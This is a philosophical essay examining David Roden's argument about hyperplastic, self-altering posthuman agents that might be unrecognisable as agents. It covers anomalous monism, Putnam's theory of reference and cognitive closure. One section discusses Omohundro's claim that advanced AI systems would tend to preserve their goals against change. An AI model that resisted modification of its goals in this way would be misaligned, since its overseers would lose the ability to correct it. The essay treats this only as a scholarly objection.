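# Whether something can be an agent if no recognisable criterion of agency applies to it

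## The question and the dilemma it leads to

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts, and does not merely have things happen in it or to it. Somebody who opens a window acts, but a window that blows open in a storm does not, and neither does a patient whose leg jerks when the doctor taps the knee. Philosophers agree about most such cases but disagree about what distinguishes actions from other events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson takes an action to be behaviour under an intentional description. On this view, the person at the window meant to do something, while the patient did not mean to do anything by the jerk. Other philosophers require less than this for action, and some require much more.

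The usual examples are all agents that people recognise easily. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, the philosopher David Roden (2018) asks whether there could be an agent that we could not recognise as one, and whether we can even think of such an agent. He presents his answer as a dialogue between Scylla and Charybdis, the two monsters of Greek myth who sat on either side of a narrow strait, so that a sailor avoiding one came within reach of the other.

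Scylla opens with the hyperplastic agent, an imagined being that can alter any part of its own structure as finely as it likes and keep the power to do so. She argues that nobody could recognise such a being as an agent, so our criteria for attributing agency do not cover all agents, and the concept "extends beyond our capacity to recognize instances of it". Charybdis finds this absurd and asks, "How does any concept have an extension it is not applicable to?" She holds that being an agent must coincide with being recognisable as one, so hyperplastic beings are not agents if they are as unreadable as Scylla claims. Scylla's position is the extension view, and Charybdis's is the recognisability view.

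Roden thinks both positions run into trouble. If Charybdis is right, and an agent must be recognisable as one, somebody has to say who does the recognising. Roden doubts that anyone can do so without relying on an interpreter whose own agency remains unexplained. That leaves only the thin claim that agents are whatever we call agents, given our background practices, which doesn't help somebody asking about a future in which we may no longer exist. If Scylla is right, some agents satisfy none of our criteria, and we have no way to tell when one is present.

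The imagined hyperplastic being supports Scylla less than defenders of that position suppose. Roden defines "hyperplastic" as a kind of agent, so they have assumed that the being acts before they argue that nobody could tell. Defenders of Charybdis can accept that it has every power to alter itself and still refuse to call it an agent.

### Why posthumans have to be agents

Roden's interest in the question comes from what he calls speculative posthumanism, the thesis that a technological process started by humans could produce powerful nonhuman agents. He distinguishes this from transhumanism, the view that it would be good to use technology to enhance capacities such as intelligence or empathy. Speculative posthumanism is only a claim about what could exist. Such agents might be better or worse than us, or beyond moral comparison with us.

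It is hard to say what would make posthumans nonhuman. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) bases the distinction on membership of a system rather than on a list of essential human features, because if there is a human essence, nobody knows what it is. He calls the system the Wide Human, a planet-wide assemblage that links biological humans to languages, legal codes, cities, domesticated animals, mobile phones and toothbrushes. The humans and the other parts depend on each other. A financial market stops without people to run it, and people cannot do long division without the numerals and routines that earlier people left them. A thing belongs to the Wide Human for as long as it needs that system to keep functioning and contributes something to it.

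Roden first defines a wide descendant as anything that results from a technically mediated process caused by a part of the Wide Human or by an earlier wide descendant. He then defines a posthuman as either a wide descendant that has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or a wide descendant of such a being. He calls this the disconnection thesis. Posthumans need not be biological descendants of humans, though they could be. A synthetic organism, an uploaded mind or an artificial intelligence could also qualify. The definition does not specify what posthumans would be like, which Roden counts as an advantage because none exist yet and so there is no information about them.

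On their own, the two clauses risk counting too many things as posthuman. A phone in a ditch used to belong to the Wide Human and no longer does anything for it. Without a further condition, every useful object would become posthuman when it lost its use. In the 2018 paper, Roden therefore stipulates that only agents can disconnect, and defines a posthuman as something that originated in the Wide Human, itself or through its ancestors, and now *acts* outside it. This excludes hulks, ruins and discarded phones because they show no agency once they lose their human function. The definition thus relies heavily on the word "acts", since Roden has deliberately emptied the rest of it of content.

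*The King of Weird Futures*, Utopia or Dystopia's review of Roden's 2014 book *Posthuman Life*, raises a doubt about the whole approach. The reviewer cannot see why leaving the Wide Human should produce anything stranger than what might emerge inside it, where there is more leverage to turn a novelty into a transformation. This does not refute Roden's definition, which requires posthumans to be independent but leaves open how strange they are. But the reviewer is right that independence and strangeness can each occur without the other. A colony of talkative robots on another planet could be fully disconnected from the Wide Human and still be easy to recognise as agents. Nor does the definition rule out an agent that nobody can recognise and that never leaves the Wide Human.

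### From persons to self-maintaining systems, and then to no criterion

The more conditions a definition of "agent" includes, the fewer things qualify. Roden places Daryl Wennemann's book *Posthuman Personhood* at the strict end. It follows Kant in holding that a true agent is a person, someone who answers to reasons and shared norms and can reflect on himself as a member of a community. If agency requires all this, we know before meeting any posthumans that they would be social and would probably have language, whatever their bodies were made of.

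Roden's name for a position of this kind is bounded posthumanism. Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, a chapter of 2017, sets out the reasoning behind it roughly as follows:

1. Every agent meets certain constraints on thought and action.
2. An agent aware of being one can work out, correctly, that the constraints hold for every agent.
3. Humans know that they are agents.
4. So humans can work out that the constraints hold for every agent.
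5. Posthumans, if there were any, would be agents.
6. So humans can work out that the constraints would hold for posthumans.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that an agent can discover the constraints from its own case. Someone could accept that all agents have something in common but deny that reflection on human agency reveals what it is. A criterion of agency would then apply to every agent, but we might be unable to recognise it, which is compatible with Scylla.

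Unbounded posthumanism drops the constraints and leaves the nature of posthumans to be settled by experience or engineering. Roden's first version still uses a definite but much looser concept of agency. An agent is a system that maintains itself, and its degree of functional autonomy depends on how well it can use its surroundings to keep going. An agent needs no language, norms or self-criticism, so the concept includes nonhuman animals, almost all of which the strict concept excludes. The phone in the ditch still doesn't qualify, so the loose concept does what Roden needed a concept of agency to do.

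He then loosens it again by asking what a system has to preserve to count as maintaining itself. The living things we know keep up a boundary or a core temperature, but a posthuman might not have fixed tolerances of any sort, and a hyperplastic agent would keep nothing constant except its power to change. If such a being is an agent, then agents do not all share self-maintenance in any sense that connects with biology. Roden ends with a second unbounded version, in which the concept is as indeterminate as it can be, and proposes to carry on without criteria. In a post on the blog Synthetic Zero, *against non philosophical humanism* (2018), he adds that we have no model of thought, meaning or subjectivity left with which to set limits to the posthuman in advance.

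A serious drawback of this last move, which Roden admits, is that the disconnection thesis no longer offers any principled way to identify a disconnection when one occurs. The problem of the phone also returns, because a rule that only agents can disconnect excludes nothing once "agent" has no settled content. The move also has weaker support than the earlier one. Anyone who thinks that a dog acts has a reason to stop requiring language and norms for agency. The reason to stop requiring self-maintenance is an imagined being that Roden describes as an ideal limit, perhaps impossible in worlds like ours, and that he introduces to unsettle our assumptions, not to prove anything.

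### Criteria, evidence and extension

Scylla refers to the criteria for *attributing* agency, which could mean either criteria of agency or evidence of it. A criterion of agency is a feature that settles, or helps to settle, what it is for something to be an agent. Evidence of agency makes it more probable that something is an agent, without being part of what agency is. For example, water falling in drops from the clouds is a criterion of rain, because that is what rain is. Open umbrellas in the street are evidence of rain, because they make it more probable that it is raining but are not part of the rain.

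If Scylla means that some agents show none of the usual signs of agency, her claim is modest, since something can be present without its usual signs, just as it can rain on a street where nobody owns an umbrella. If she means that they fail the conditions for being an agent, she seems to be describing an agent that lacks what it takes to be one. She can avoid this problem by distinguishing the criteria we happen to accept from what agency really consists in, but then she needs to explain what it consists in.

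The distinction matters most for belief-desire psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* (2015), Roden uses the example of Helen, who sees blood in the kitchen and comes to believe that someone has murdered Justin. If we also know that Helen wants the killer caught, we can explain why she is running for the phone, and we could have predicted it. Roden argues that this practice would fail completely with hyperplastic agents. Whether that failure counts against their being agents depends on whether having beliefs and desires is a criterion of agency or only evidence of it. A being without them does not act if they are a criterion, but if they are only evidence, it may act in some other way, and we have lost our best clue that it does.

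Charybdis's term "extension" means all the things a concept is true of, whether or not anyone has applied the concept to them. The extension of "horse" includes horses that died before there were people to name them. Past use does not determine a concept's extension, as Roden shows in the 2017 chapter with an example that goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Let "shmorse" be true of a thing if it is a horse and somebody observes it before the year 30,000, or if it is a cat and nobody observes it before then. Every correct use of "horse" to date fits "shmorse" equally well, but the two words apply to different animals among those that nobody observes before that year. Roden uses the example against the idea that following a rule is just behaving with a certain regularity, but it also bears on Scylla. Something has to determine how a concept applies to cases we have not met. Ancestry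 and anatomy do this for horses, and Scylla needs something that does it for agents.

Charybdis's question also has a weakness, which is that "applicable" is ambiguous. If it means that the concept is true of the thing, then every concept is trivially applicable to everything in its extension, which Scylla never denied. If it means that somebody could tell that the concept is true of the thing, then Charybdis is making a substantial claim, and its plausibility depends on who that somebody is.

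### Four things "unrecognisable" can mean

The descriptions of the two monsters leave open who would have to fail to recognise the agent, and how thoroughly. There are at least four possibilities. This classification is not Roden's and serves only to stop the two speakers from talking past each other.

- Not yet recognised by anyone. Nobody has come across the agent, or looked at it properly, like an animal in an unexplored ocean trench.
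- Not recognisable by humans. Our senses, memory or concepts fall short, though another kind of observer might manage. A cat watching a chess game is in this position with regard to a queen sacrifice.
- Not recognisable by any observer with feasible resources. The facts are there, but working them out would take more time, energy or access than any observer could have. Some prime numbers are too long for anyone ever to write down.
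- Not recognisable by any possible observer under any description. No being, however well equipped and in whatever vocabulary, could pick the thing out as an agent.

The 2018 paper refers to "agents we could not see, interpret or recognize as agents". "Could not" excludes agents that merely haven't been discovered, and "we", like Scylla's "our capacity", suggests human limits. Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, had already written of posthumans who might be "unintelligible in human terms". In a passage quoted by the blog Synthetic Zero in *dark posthumanism the weird template* (2016), he calls them "effectively uninterpretable", which could refer to either human limits or the limits of feasible resources. None of these phrases covers every possible observer unless one takes "we" to include all of them.

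Some of Roden's earlier work suggests the opposite. In the 2013 paper he denied that there were grounds for calling posthumans uninterpretable by humans in principle. He argued that we might understand much of what we now fail to understand if conditions were ideal, and that if humans have no essence, there is no fixed set of things they can never interpret. He also imagined go-betweens able to think in both a human and a posthuman format. The 2015 paper is more pessimistic and calls hyperplastic agents "radically uninterpretable", but there Roden is discussing interpretation through belief-desire psychology. Hyperplastic agents would have to use "an entirely different idiom" to understand themselves and one another, and we could not understand them without giving up the framework we now use for ourselves. If a being's own kind can understand it in another idiom, then some possible observers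 can interpret it, and we may eventually be able to as well.

The abstract of the 2018 paper contains a stronger-sounding claim, that no theory of agency could apply to all agents. But this claim still does not imply that an agent could exist that nobody could ever recognise, because each agent might be recognisable under some theory even if no single theory applies to them all.

Scylla's position is easy to accept if an agent is merely undiscovered, since a horse on the steppe is a horse even if nobody has found it. It is only slightly harder to accept if human limits prevent us from recognising the agent, since queen sacrifices are real even though cats can't understand them. A defender of Charybdis might object that cats never had the concept of chess, whereas we do have the concept of agency. But we also have the concept of a prime number, and it applies to numbers that nobody could write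 down. This comparison gives Scylla only limited support, because we have a criterion for primes and lack only the means to check it, whereas the criteria for agency themselves are supposed not to apply to a hyperplastic agent.

The Charybdis objection is clearest when no possible observer could recognise the agent under any description. No sign, test or vocabulary would then distinguish it from something that does not act, so it is hard to say what calling it an agent adds. But this difficulty is not a contradiction, and it will not persuade a philosopher who thinks there can be truths that are impossible to discover.

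The two horns of the dilemma, Scylla and Charybdis, may be compatible. Scylla concerns *our* capacity to recognise agents, while Charybdis concerns whether agents are recognisable, without specifying by whom. If Scylla refers to humans and Charybdis to any possible observer, both can be true. Humans would then be unable to recognise some agents, but every agent would be recognisable to some possible observer. The two conflict only if they refer to the same observers.

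## The self-altering agent that no interpreter could read

Scylla requires the hyperplastic agent to be unrecognisable. The 2018 paper explains the reason only briefly, but Roden gives the full argument in the 2015 paper, where he asks whether such an agent, or anyone dealing with it, would have any use for belief-desire psychology.

He illustrates the agent's powers with the taste of milk. Suppose an agent associates the taste with unpleasant memories. A human might need hours of cognitive behavioural therapy to get rid of the association. A hyperplastic agent finds the parts of its brain that store the memories and breaks the links through which the memory of milk triggers them. "Brain" here means whatever part of the agent handles thought, perception and the control of behaviour, and it need not be biological. The agent could alter any of its other beliefs or values in the same way.

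### Davidson's anomalous monism

The argument takes its main premise from anomalous monism, Davidson's theory of how minds fit into the physical world. Davidson wanted to keep three claims that seem to conflict:

- Mental events and physical events cause one another.
- One event causes another only where a strict deterministic law covers them.
- There are no strict deterministic laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

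In Helen's case, the blood in the kitchen causes her belief that someone has murdered Justin. The second claim then requires a strict law covering both. But the belief is a mental event, and the third claim seems to rule out any such law.

Davidson's solution is that laws connect events only under certain descriptions. Helen's belief is also a physical event, and a physical description of it would not mention belief or murder. The strict law connects the events under their physical descriptions. The theory is a monism because Davidson holds that all events are physical, and it is anomalous, or lawless, because no strict laws apply to mental events described as mental.

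Davidson defends the third claim by arguing that we attribute beliefs by making sense of the whole person. Suppose that Helen fetches a mop and grumbles about the butcher's leaking parcel instead of running for the phone. We would conclude that she never thought anyone had been murdered. Our account of what she believed when she saw the blood would change, even though we would have learned nothing new about her brain at that moment. More evidence of this kind can always turn up, so Davidson thinks that no fixed scheme could translate physical states into beliefs.

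### The argument in steps

Roden's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A hyperplastic agent can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of its physical or functional structure and still be an agent with the same power.
2. Each of its mental states is also a physical state.
3. So for any mental state it is in, there is some physical change after which the old mental description would no longer be true of it.
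4. No laws lead from a physical change to its mental result, so the agent cannot use laws to work out what it would believe or want afterwards.
5. Rough generalisations from its past changes don't help either. They are reliable only for creatures whose basic structure stays fairly constant, and the structure of a hyperplastic agent does not.
6. The agent has what Roden calls an Agenda. It does not alter itself at random, but wants changes that will not kill it or end its hyperplasticity, and that achieve whatever else is on the Agenda.
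7. An Agenda can guide the agent only if it describes results that the agent can reliably infer from its physical make-up. Beliefs and desires are not results of that kind, so the agent cannot state its Agenda in terms of them.
8. Other hyperplastic agents have the same difficulty in predicting it, and so do humans. Radical interpretation, the attempt to work out what a stranger means and believes from behaviour and circumstances alone, also relies on belief-desire psychology, so it would fail.

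A person who believes that Lima is the capital of Peru can expect to keep believing it until they find evidence against it. A hyperplastic agent cannot expect this, because a change it makes to itself for some other purpose might delete the belief.

Roden calls the outcome instrumental elimination, meaning that talk of beliefs and desires would be useless to hyperplastic agents and to anyone who wanted to understand one. He does not claim that beliefs and desires are unreal, or that a better scientific theory will replace them. Anti-reductionists should find his argument uncomfortable, because it starts from their own premise that psychology cannot be reduced to physics. They normally use that premise to argue that physics cannot replace everyday psychology, but Roden uses it to argue that psychology could lose its use anyway.

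### Rough predictions without strict laws

Davidson's third claim rules out only strict laws, and people often make useful predictions without them. Nobody knows a strict law linking caffeine to alertness, but people who drink coffee before a night shift rely on a rough generalisation that usually holds. Anomalous monism, if true, also applies to humans. We have never had laws that lead from brains to beliefs, yet we interpret each other reasonably well. The lack of laws alone therefore cannot make an agent unreadable, so the argument depends heavily on step 5.

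Roden defends that step by arguing that a hyperplastic agent is "protean", so it cannot assume that what held in one phase of its existence will hold in the next. But an agent that can alter every part of itself won't necessarily do so. It might leave most parts alone for long periods, and rough generalisations about it would hold during those periods. Somebody who is free to move house tomorrow may still live at the same address for thirty years, and the postman can reasonably assume that he is still there. Roden could reply that an outside observer cannot know when the next change will come. This is a fair point about the observer, but the agent makes the changes itself and can decide to make few of them.

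The milk example creates a further problem, because to get rid of the unpleasant association, the agent has to know which parts of its brain store the memories and how breaking the links will change its feelings about milk. This requires predicting a mental result from a physical change, and according to step 4, no law supports such predictions. If rough generalisations support the prediction instead, they are useful to the agent after all, at least for small changes to a structure that it already knows. If nothing supports it, the agent can still cut the links, but it has no reason to expect that it will mind milk any less. Roden could drop the example without losing the argument, but it is his only concrete example of a hyperplastic agent at work, and it shows the agent successfully using psychology that he says would be unusable for it.

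The agent might also be able to test a change before making it. A being that can rebuild any part of itself could perhaps build a duplicate, make the change in the duplicate first and then talk to it. The 2018 paper accepts that mental life depends on the physical state of the body. If so, the change should affect the original's mind in much the same way as the duplicate's, as long as their surroundings do not differ in ways that matter. The agent needs no law for this, and because the duplicate has its present structure, it isn't relying on results from some earlier phase. The test would miss effects that take years to appear, and it would fail if the change made the duplicate unreadable. But an agent could learn a good deal about its next state in this way, and Roden's argument does not rule this out.

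A narrower claim survives these objections. An agent that made large changes throughout its structure, quickly and without testing them, could not guide itself by predictions about its own beliefs and desires, and other people could not predict them any better. This is still an interesting result, but it depends on how the agent uses its power to alter itself, which the definition does not specify.

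### If psychology does reduce to physics

In the 2015 paper, Roden assumes without argument that anomalous monism is right or can be repaired, and he mentions some ways a critic could resist it. Davidson argues against reduction by bridge laws, which match each kind of psychological state with a kind of physical state. A critic could defend a form of reduction that does not use such laws. The critic could also argue that psychology is not special, because perhaps every scientific theory has to borrow terms from outside to say which real systems it applies to.

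If such a critic is right and the reduction supplies reliable links from physical states to mental ones, most of the argument fails. Before making a change, the agent could work out the physical result and then derive what it would believe and want. It could put "stop minding the taste of milk, but keep my friends" on its Agenda and check each proposed change against that. An interpreter who knew the agent's structure and the links could also derive what it would believe and want. Humans might still fail, but only because they couldn't examine the structure closely enough or do the calculation in time.

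Rejecting reduction is also not enough to get Roden's conclusion. In the 2018 paper, Roden calls it a modest assumption that mental life depends on the body's physical state "without being reducible to it or inferable from it". But something can be irreducible to the physical facts and still be inferable from them. A dualist may think that pain is something over and above nervous activity, and also that fixed laws determine which nervous activity produces which pain. On this view, anyone who knows the laws can infer the pain from the physical facts. Roden's argument requires mental states that nobody can infer in this way, and many opponents of reduction would not accept that there are any. Davidson has a reason to accept it in his view of how we attribute beliefs, but someone who doesn't share that view has no obvious reason to agree.

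### An agent that protects its goals

Roden took the idea of the hyperplastic agent from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, whose work also suggests an objection to it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He argues that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. Self-improving systems will then tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, which assign each outcome a number according to how strongly the system prefers it. In a later summary of his work, Omohundro lists goal preservation among the drives.

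The argument for goal preservation is that an agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. Suppose a robot whose only goal is to win at chess considers a change that would make it care about draughts instead. Its future self would win fewer games of chess, so it has a reason not to make the change. If hyperplastic agents reason like this, they will leave alone whatever their goals depend on. Part of their structure would then stay constant, and rough generalisations about what they want would still hold. An observer could know that the robot will still be trying to win at chess next year, however much it has rebuilt itself.

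The 2015 paper credits Omohundro with the inspiration and does not discuss this objection, but Roden's argument can be used to reply to it. An agent can protect a goal only if it can tell which changes would damage that goal. If the goal is a desire, and no law or reliable generalisation leads from physical changes to desires, the agent cannot tell, so wanting to keep the desire does not help. The agent would instead have to put something it can check on its Agenda, such as a physical arrangement, and this need not correspond to any desire we could recognise.

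The reply has a gap, because an agent that cannot tell which changes are safe could make very few of them. If it leaves nearly all of its structure as it is, it doesn't need to know which part carries the desire for chess. It would still be hyperplastic by definition, since it would keep the power to change itself, but it would be about as readable as any other cautious creature. So a strong enough concern for its goals could lead the agent to stop using its plasticity, and Roden's argument would then not apply to it.

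How much this damages Scylla's case depends on whether all hyperplastic agents would protect their goals or only some would. *AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses Omohundro's paper, finds that it strongly supports a weak claim, that an AI with a single goal could develop the drives he describes. The claim that AIs in general would have these drives needs more assumptions, and the assessment suggests humans as possible counterexamples. People do sometimes try to change what they want, as when a smoker hopes to lose the desire for cigarettes. The objection needs the general claim to show that every hyperplastic agent would stay readable. The weak claim shows only that some of them might, which Scylla can accept because she needs only one possible agent that nobody can recognise.

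Observation probably can't settle the point at present. In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel complains that the abstract arguments about whether values survive self-improvement concern agents nobody has built and properties nobody can measure, so careful thinkers can disagree for decades. His complaint applies to Roden's unreadable agent as much as to Omohundro's goal-protecting one.

### Unreadable, but with an Agenda

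Even if all these objections fail and nobody could ever say what a hyperplastic agent believes or wants, it would not follow that no criterion of agency applies to it. Belief-desire psychology is one way of picking out agents, and the argument would show only that this way fails. To show that an uninterpretable agent is also unrecognisable as an agent, the argument needs the further premise that anyone who recognises an agent must be able to say what it believes and wants. The 2015 paper doesn't argue for this premise, which is doubtful. Scholars recognise Linear A, a script from ancient Crete, as writing, although nobody has deciphered it. The comparison is imperfect, since Linear A looks like other scripts that people can read and a hyperplastic agent might not look like any agent we know. But it shows that recognising what kind of thing something is can be easier than interpreting it.

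The Agenda makes the problem worse for Scylla. According to the 2015 paper, the agent selects some changes and avoids others because it wants to survive, keep its hyperplasticity and achieve its other aims. Selecting what to do to serve an aim is close to what most philosophers mean by acting. If hyperplastic agents understand one another in some other idiom, as Roden supposes, an interpreter who mastered it could presumably read the Agenda, see that the agent's changes served it, and conclude that the agent was acting. A criterion such as "has aims and selects its behaviour to achieve them" would then apply to the agent, even though its aims were not desires in our sense.

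Roden more or less concedes this in the 2017 chapter, where he writes that creatures who use language and reasons as we do could not interpret hyperplastic agents, "which is not to say that they would be uninterpretable tout court" (altogether). This fits the argument, since the difficulty was always with one particular vocabulary. But the 2018 exchange between Scylla and Charybdis starts from hyperplastic agents that are "unrecognizable as agents", without that qualification.

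Scylla might answer that the Agenda is only a convenient way of speaking. Perhaps the being has no aims, and some physical process merely brings it into one state rather than another. The description would then no longer contain a criterion that the being meets, but it would also no longer contain a reason to call it an agent, and Charybdis could say that it is just a very complicated process. The 2015 paper leaves some room for this answer, since Roden first supposes that every hyperplastic agent has an Agenda and later writes only of what follows "if" they have them. Scylla needs an agent that clearly acts and clearly meets no criterion, and neither option gives her one.

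### Three definitions of the hyperplastic agent

Roden defines the hyperplastic agent slightly differently in each of the three papers.

| Paper | What the agent can alter | What it can keep while doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Roden, 2015 | any part of its functional or physical structure | its agency and its hyperplasticity |
| Roden, 2017 | its structure | its agency and its hyperplasticity |
| Roden, 2018 | its body or structure | its hyperplasticity |

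The 2015 and 2017 versions stipulate that the being can alter itself and remain an agent. This assumes that agency can survive changes to any part of the structure, and that there is a fact about whether it has survived a given change. Neither assumption is absurd, since a university can replace its buildings, staff and statutes one after another and remain a university. But in that case we can say what has continued, for instance that somebody was always teaching and awarding degrees. If something similar continues through all the agent's changes and makes it an agent, that thing is a good candidate for a criterion of agency. If nothing does, agency persists only by stipulation, and somebody who doubts that such an agent is possible has no reason to change his mind.

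The 2018 version stipulates only that hyperplasticity survives. The omission may be just an abbreviation, but it changes what the definition guarantees. The definition applies only to agents, so the being starts as one, but the definition doesn't guarantee that it will still be one after a thousand alterations. If the power to alter oneself is enough to make something an agent, then that power is a criterion of agency, and every hyperplastic being meets it. If the power is not enough, the being might at some point stop acting and merely change, and an observer who didn't recognise it as an agent would then be right.

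It is also hard to say what the power is. Wind and temperature change a cloud's shape in very fine ways, but a hyperplastic being has to make its own changes. The difference between making a change and undergoing one is very close to the difference between acting and having something happen to one, so the 2018 definition relies on an idea of agency even where it no longer mentions agency. The power to change is also the one thing that stays constant in such a being. If that power already includes doing something, somebody who could detect it could use it to recognise hyperplastic agents.

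Roden calls hyperplasticity an ideal limit and says the interesting question is whether we can approach it. In a note to the 2017 chapter, he gives a fictional example of an early approach to this limit. Neil Cassidy, the neuroscientist in R. Scott Bakker's thriller *Neuropath*, becomes a "beta test" hyperplastic when he uses his own neurotechnology on himself.

A being that only approaches the limit would keep some of its structure constant some of the time. Belief-desire psychology would work for shorter periods or over a narrower range of behaviour. We might predict what such a being will do this afternoon but not what it will want next month. In this argument, Roden doesn't identify any point before the limit at which we could no longer recognise it as an agent.

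## The view that agency reaches beyond our power to recognise it

The hyperplastic agent is a doubtful example of an agent that nobody could recognise, but the extension view does not depend on it. Many concepts cover things that nobody can pick out, and a defender can ask why agency should be an exception. The best support comes from the American philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, who changed how their colleagues think about words such as "gold" and "water".

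### Gold that nobody can identify

Charybdis's question about extension has force if having a concept means having a way to recognise its instances. Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), attributes this assumption to Rudolf Carnap and others who tied the meaning of a statement to how one would verify it. For them, the concept of gold ideally had to provide a test for whether something is gold.

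Putnam rejects this. Suppose a piece of metal passes every test for gold that Archimedes could have carried out, but a modern laboratory can show that it is something else. Archimedes would have called it gold, and Putnam thinks he would have been wrong, because the Greek word for gold covered the same stuff as ours. If somebody asks who is to say so, Putnam answers "we are (using the best theory available today)". The tests for gold have improved enormously in two thousand years, but the extension of the word has hardly changed.

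Scylla needs things that are agents but don't look like agents, the reverse of the metal that looks like gold but isn't. Putnam's account allows for this too, since he notes that a thing can belong to a kind without having its usual surface features. A lump of gold so discoloured that it failed every ancient test would still have been gold.

On this account, we define a word like "water" by pointing to a sample. Somebody points at a glass and says "this is water", assuming that the glass holds the same liquid as most of what other people call water. Anything else is water if it is the same liquid as the sample. Whether two liquids are the same depends on their important physical properties, which the speaker doesn't need to know and which may take centuries to discover. If the glass turns out to contain something else, such as gin, the speaker withdraws the definition.

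Putnam illustrates this with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet just like ours except that the liquid in its seas has a different chemical formula, which he abbreviates to XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told XYZ from water. A speaker on each planet might also have had exactly the same thoughts about what they called "water". Yet the Earth word was true of H2O and the Twin Earth word of XYZ, because the samples were different.

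Kripke reached similar conclusions independently. In his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*, he points out that people named the planet Hesperus for its position in the evening sky, but it would still have been the same planet if it had never appeared there. People used the position to fix which thing they were naming, but that position is not essential to the planet. Kripke adds that we can discover what is essential to a thing by investigation.

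Applied to agency, this gives Scylla a good answer to Charybdis. Children learn about agents from samples such as their parents, the family dog and themselves, which they pick out by marks such as moving with a purpose and reacting to what others do. If "agent" works like "gold", it applies to whatever shares the nature of the samples, with or without the marks. The concept can then be true of things that our tests don't allow us to pick out. Scylla also doesn't need an account of what agency consists in, just as Archimedes didn't need to know about atomic numbers to talk about gold.

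A critic could object that there is no fact about what is gold apart from what some theory counts as gold. Putnam replies that such a critic should give up the notion of extension, because a word's extension is just what the word is true of. The critic could still speak of what it was reasonable to call gold at a given time. Putnam's reply applies to Charybdis, who states her position in terms of extension. She could restate it as a claim about what it is reasonable to call an agent, but Scylla doesn't dispute that we would have no good grounds for calling a hyperplastic being an agent.

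The gold example doesn't support Scylla enough, though. Putnam thinks Archimedes could have found out about the odd metal. It might have separated into two metals when melted, or vaporised at an unusual temperature, and Archimedes could have seen this and concluded that it might not be gold. Putnam's example of a truth that nobody could ever verify is instead that there might be infinitely many binary stars (pairs of stars that orbit each other). This might be unverifiable only because there are too many stars to count. Each pair might be easy to recognise, so the example doesn't show that a single thing could be impossible to recognise.

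### Properties that human minds cannot grasp

Colin McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, argues that humans may never be able to understand some properties. He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property. Because minds are biological products, he expects them to differ in what they can grasp, so a monkey may be able to grasp what a rat cannot. Monkeys presumably can't understand what an electron is, but electrons still exist. McGinn sides with Thomas Nagel, who defends the existence of realities that we cannot conceive.

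McGinn's main example is consciousness. He thinks some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces conscious experience, because otherwise the connection would be a miracle. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain, and he argues that studying the brain won't let us grasp the property either. He concludes that the link seems mysterious only because our understanding is limited.

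Perhaps the nature of agency is also closed to us. Charybdis might ask how our concept could then be about it, and the account of "water" suggests a reply. McGinn describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as David Hume believed human minds do. Such a mind could never form the concept of a molecule. But it could point at a lake and use a word for whatever is the same liquid, and if Putnam is right, that word would apply to H2O. In the same way, our word "agent" could apply to things because of a nature we will never understand.

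But we can recognise things without understanding their nature. If McGinn is right, nobody will ever understand what makes a brain conscious, yet we can easily tell that a friend is conscious. People also recognised water long before they knew any chemistry. Closure would matter mainly when the usual signs were missing and only knowledge of the underlying nature could settle the question, as with a hyperplastic being.

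McGinn also has a reason to believe in his hidden property, since we know there are conscious beings and he thinks something must explain them. We know of no fact that unrecognisable agents are needed to explain. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that the closure thesis is an intuition and not properly an argument, and adds that McGinn acknowledges this. The objection is less serious for Scylla than for McGinn, because he wants to show that human minds are closed to a particular property, while she needs only the weaker claim that they could be closed to some property.

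### What agents learn from being agents

Someone might object that we can't be that ignorant of agency, because we are agents ourselves and know it from the inside. This supposed self-knowledge is the basis for bounded posthumanism's assumption that an agent can work out from its own case what holds for every agent. Roden replies that having an experience may teach us very little about it.

Roden, in *Nature's Dark Domain* (2013), calls a feature of experience dark if having it gives a person no understanding, explicit or implicit, of its nature. For example, listeners can discriminate more than a thousand differences of frequency, but even trained musicians can identify far fewer musical intervals. People can distinguish around ten million colour differences when they compare samples side by side, but have only about thirty words for colours. Much of what we see and hear is therefore too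 fine-grained to recognise when we meet it again.

He also compares eight seconds of *Concret PH*, a piece by Iannis Xenakis made of tiny fragments of sound, with a loop that repeats its first second eight times. Roden suspects that most listeners would notice the repetition. But they could not describe the structure that the loop lacks, or recognise it elsewhere in the piece.

In an experiment by George Sperling, people saw twelve letters and numbers for a twentieth of a second. They reported seeing all or nearly all of them, but could identify only about four. Some philosophers conclude that we experience more than we can report. Others point out that people often miss large changes in a scene, and suspect that Sperling's subjects experienced less than they thought. Both explanations suggest that introspection is an unreliable guide to experience.

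Roden thinks the same is true of time. Roden (2018) notes that time seems to flow continuously, but to know whether it does, we would have to examine the experience at ever finer grains, which is beyond our attention and memory. In *Evan Thompson on Dark Phenomena*, Roden (2014) extends the point to agency, arguing that if the deep structure of our experience of time is dark, so are the essential features of everything that supposedly involves it. Philosophers' claims about what constitutes agency could then be refuted empirically, even if they contained some insight.

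The evidence is much better for pitch and colour than for agency. One of Roden's arguments about time, which he calls "hardly a conclusive argument", relies on a theory that treats experience as a set of representations in the brain. Getting from time to agency takes a further step. Somebody who can't recognise a shade of blue may still know what it is to open a window on purpose. But a serious doubt about what reflection can teach us is enough to undermine the argument for bounded posthumanism, so Roden doesn't have to prove that agency is dark.

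However, if our own case does not show where agency ends, it does not show that agency extends to hyperplastic beings either. Roden also says that dark features can influence what people feel and do, and that scientists can study them with instruments and theories, as they study other things that nobody can observe directly. Scientists might therefore be able to discover the nature of agency in a laboratory even if nobody can discover it by introspection.

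### Whether agents share a nature

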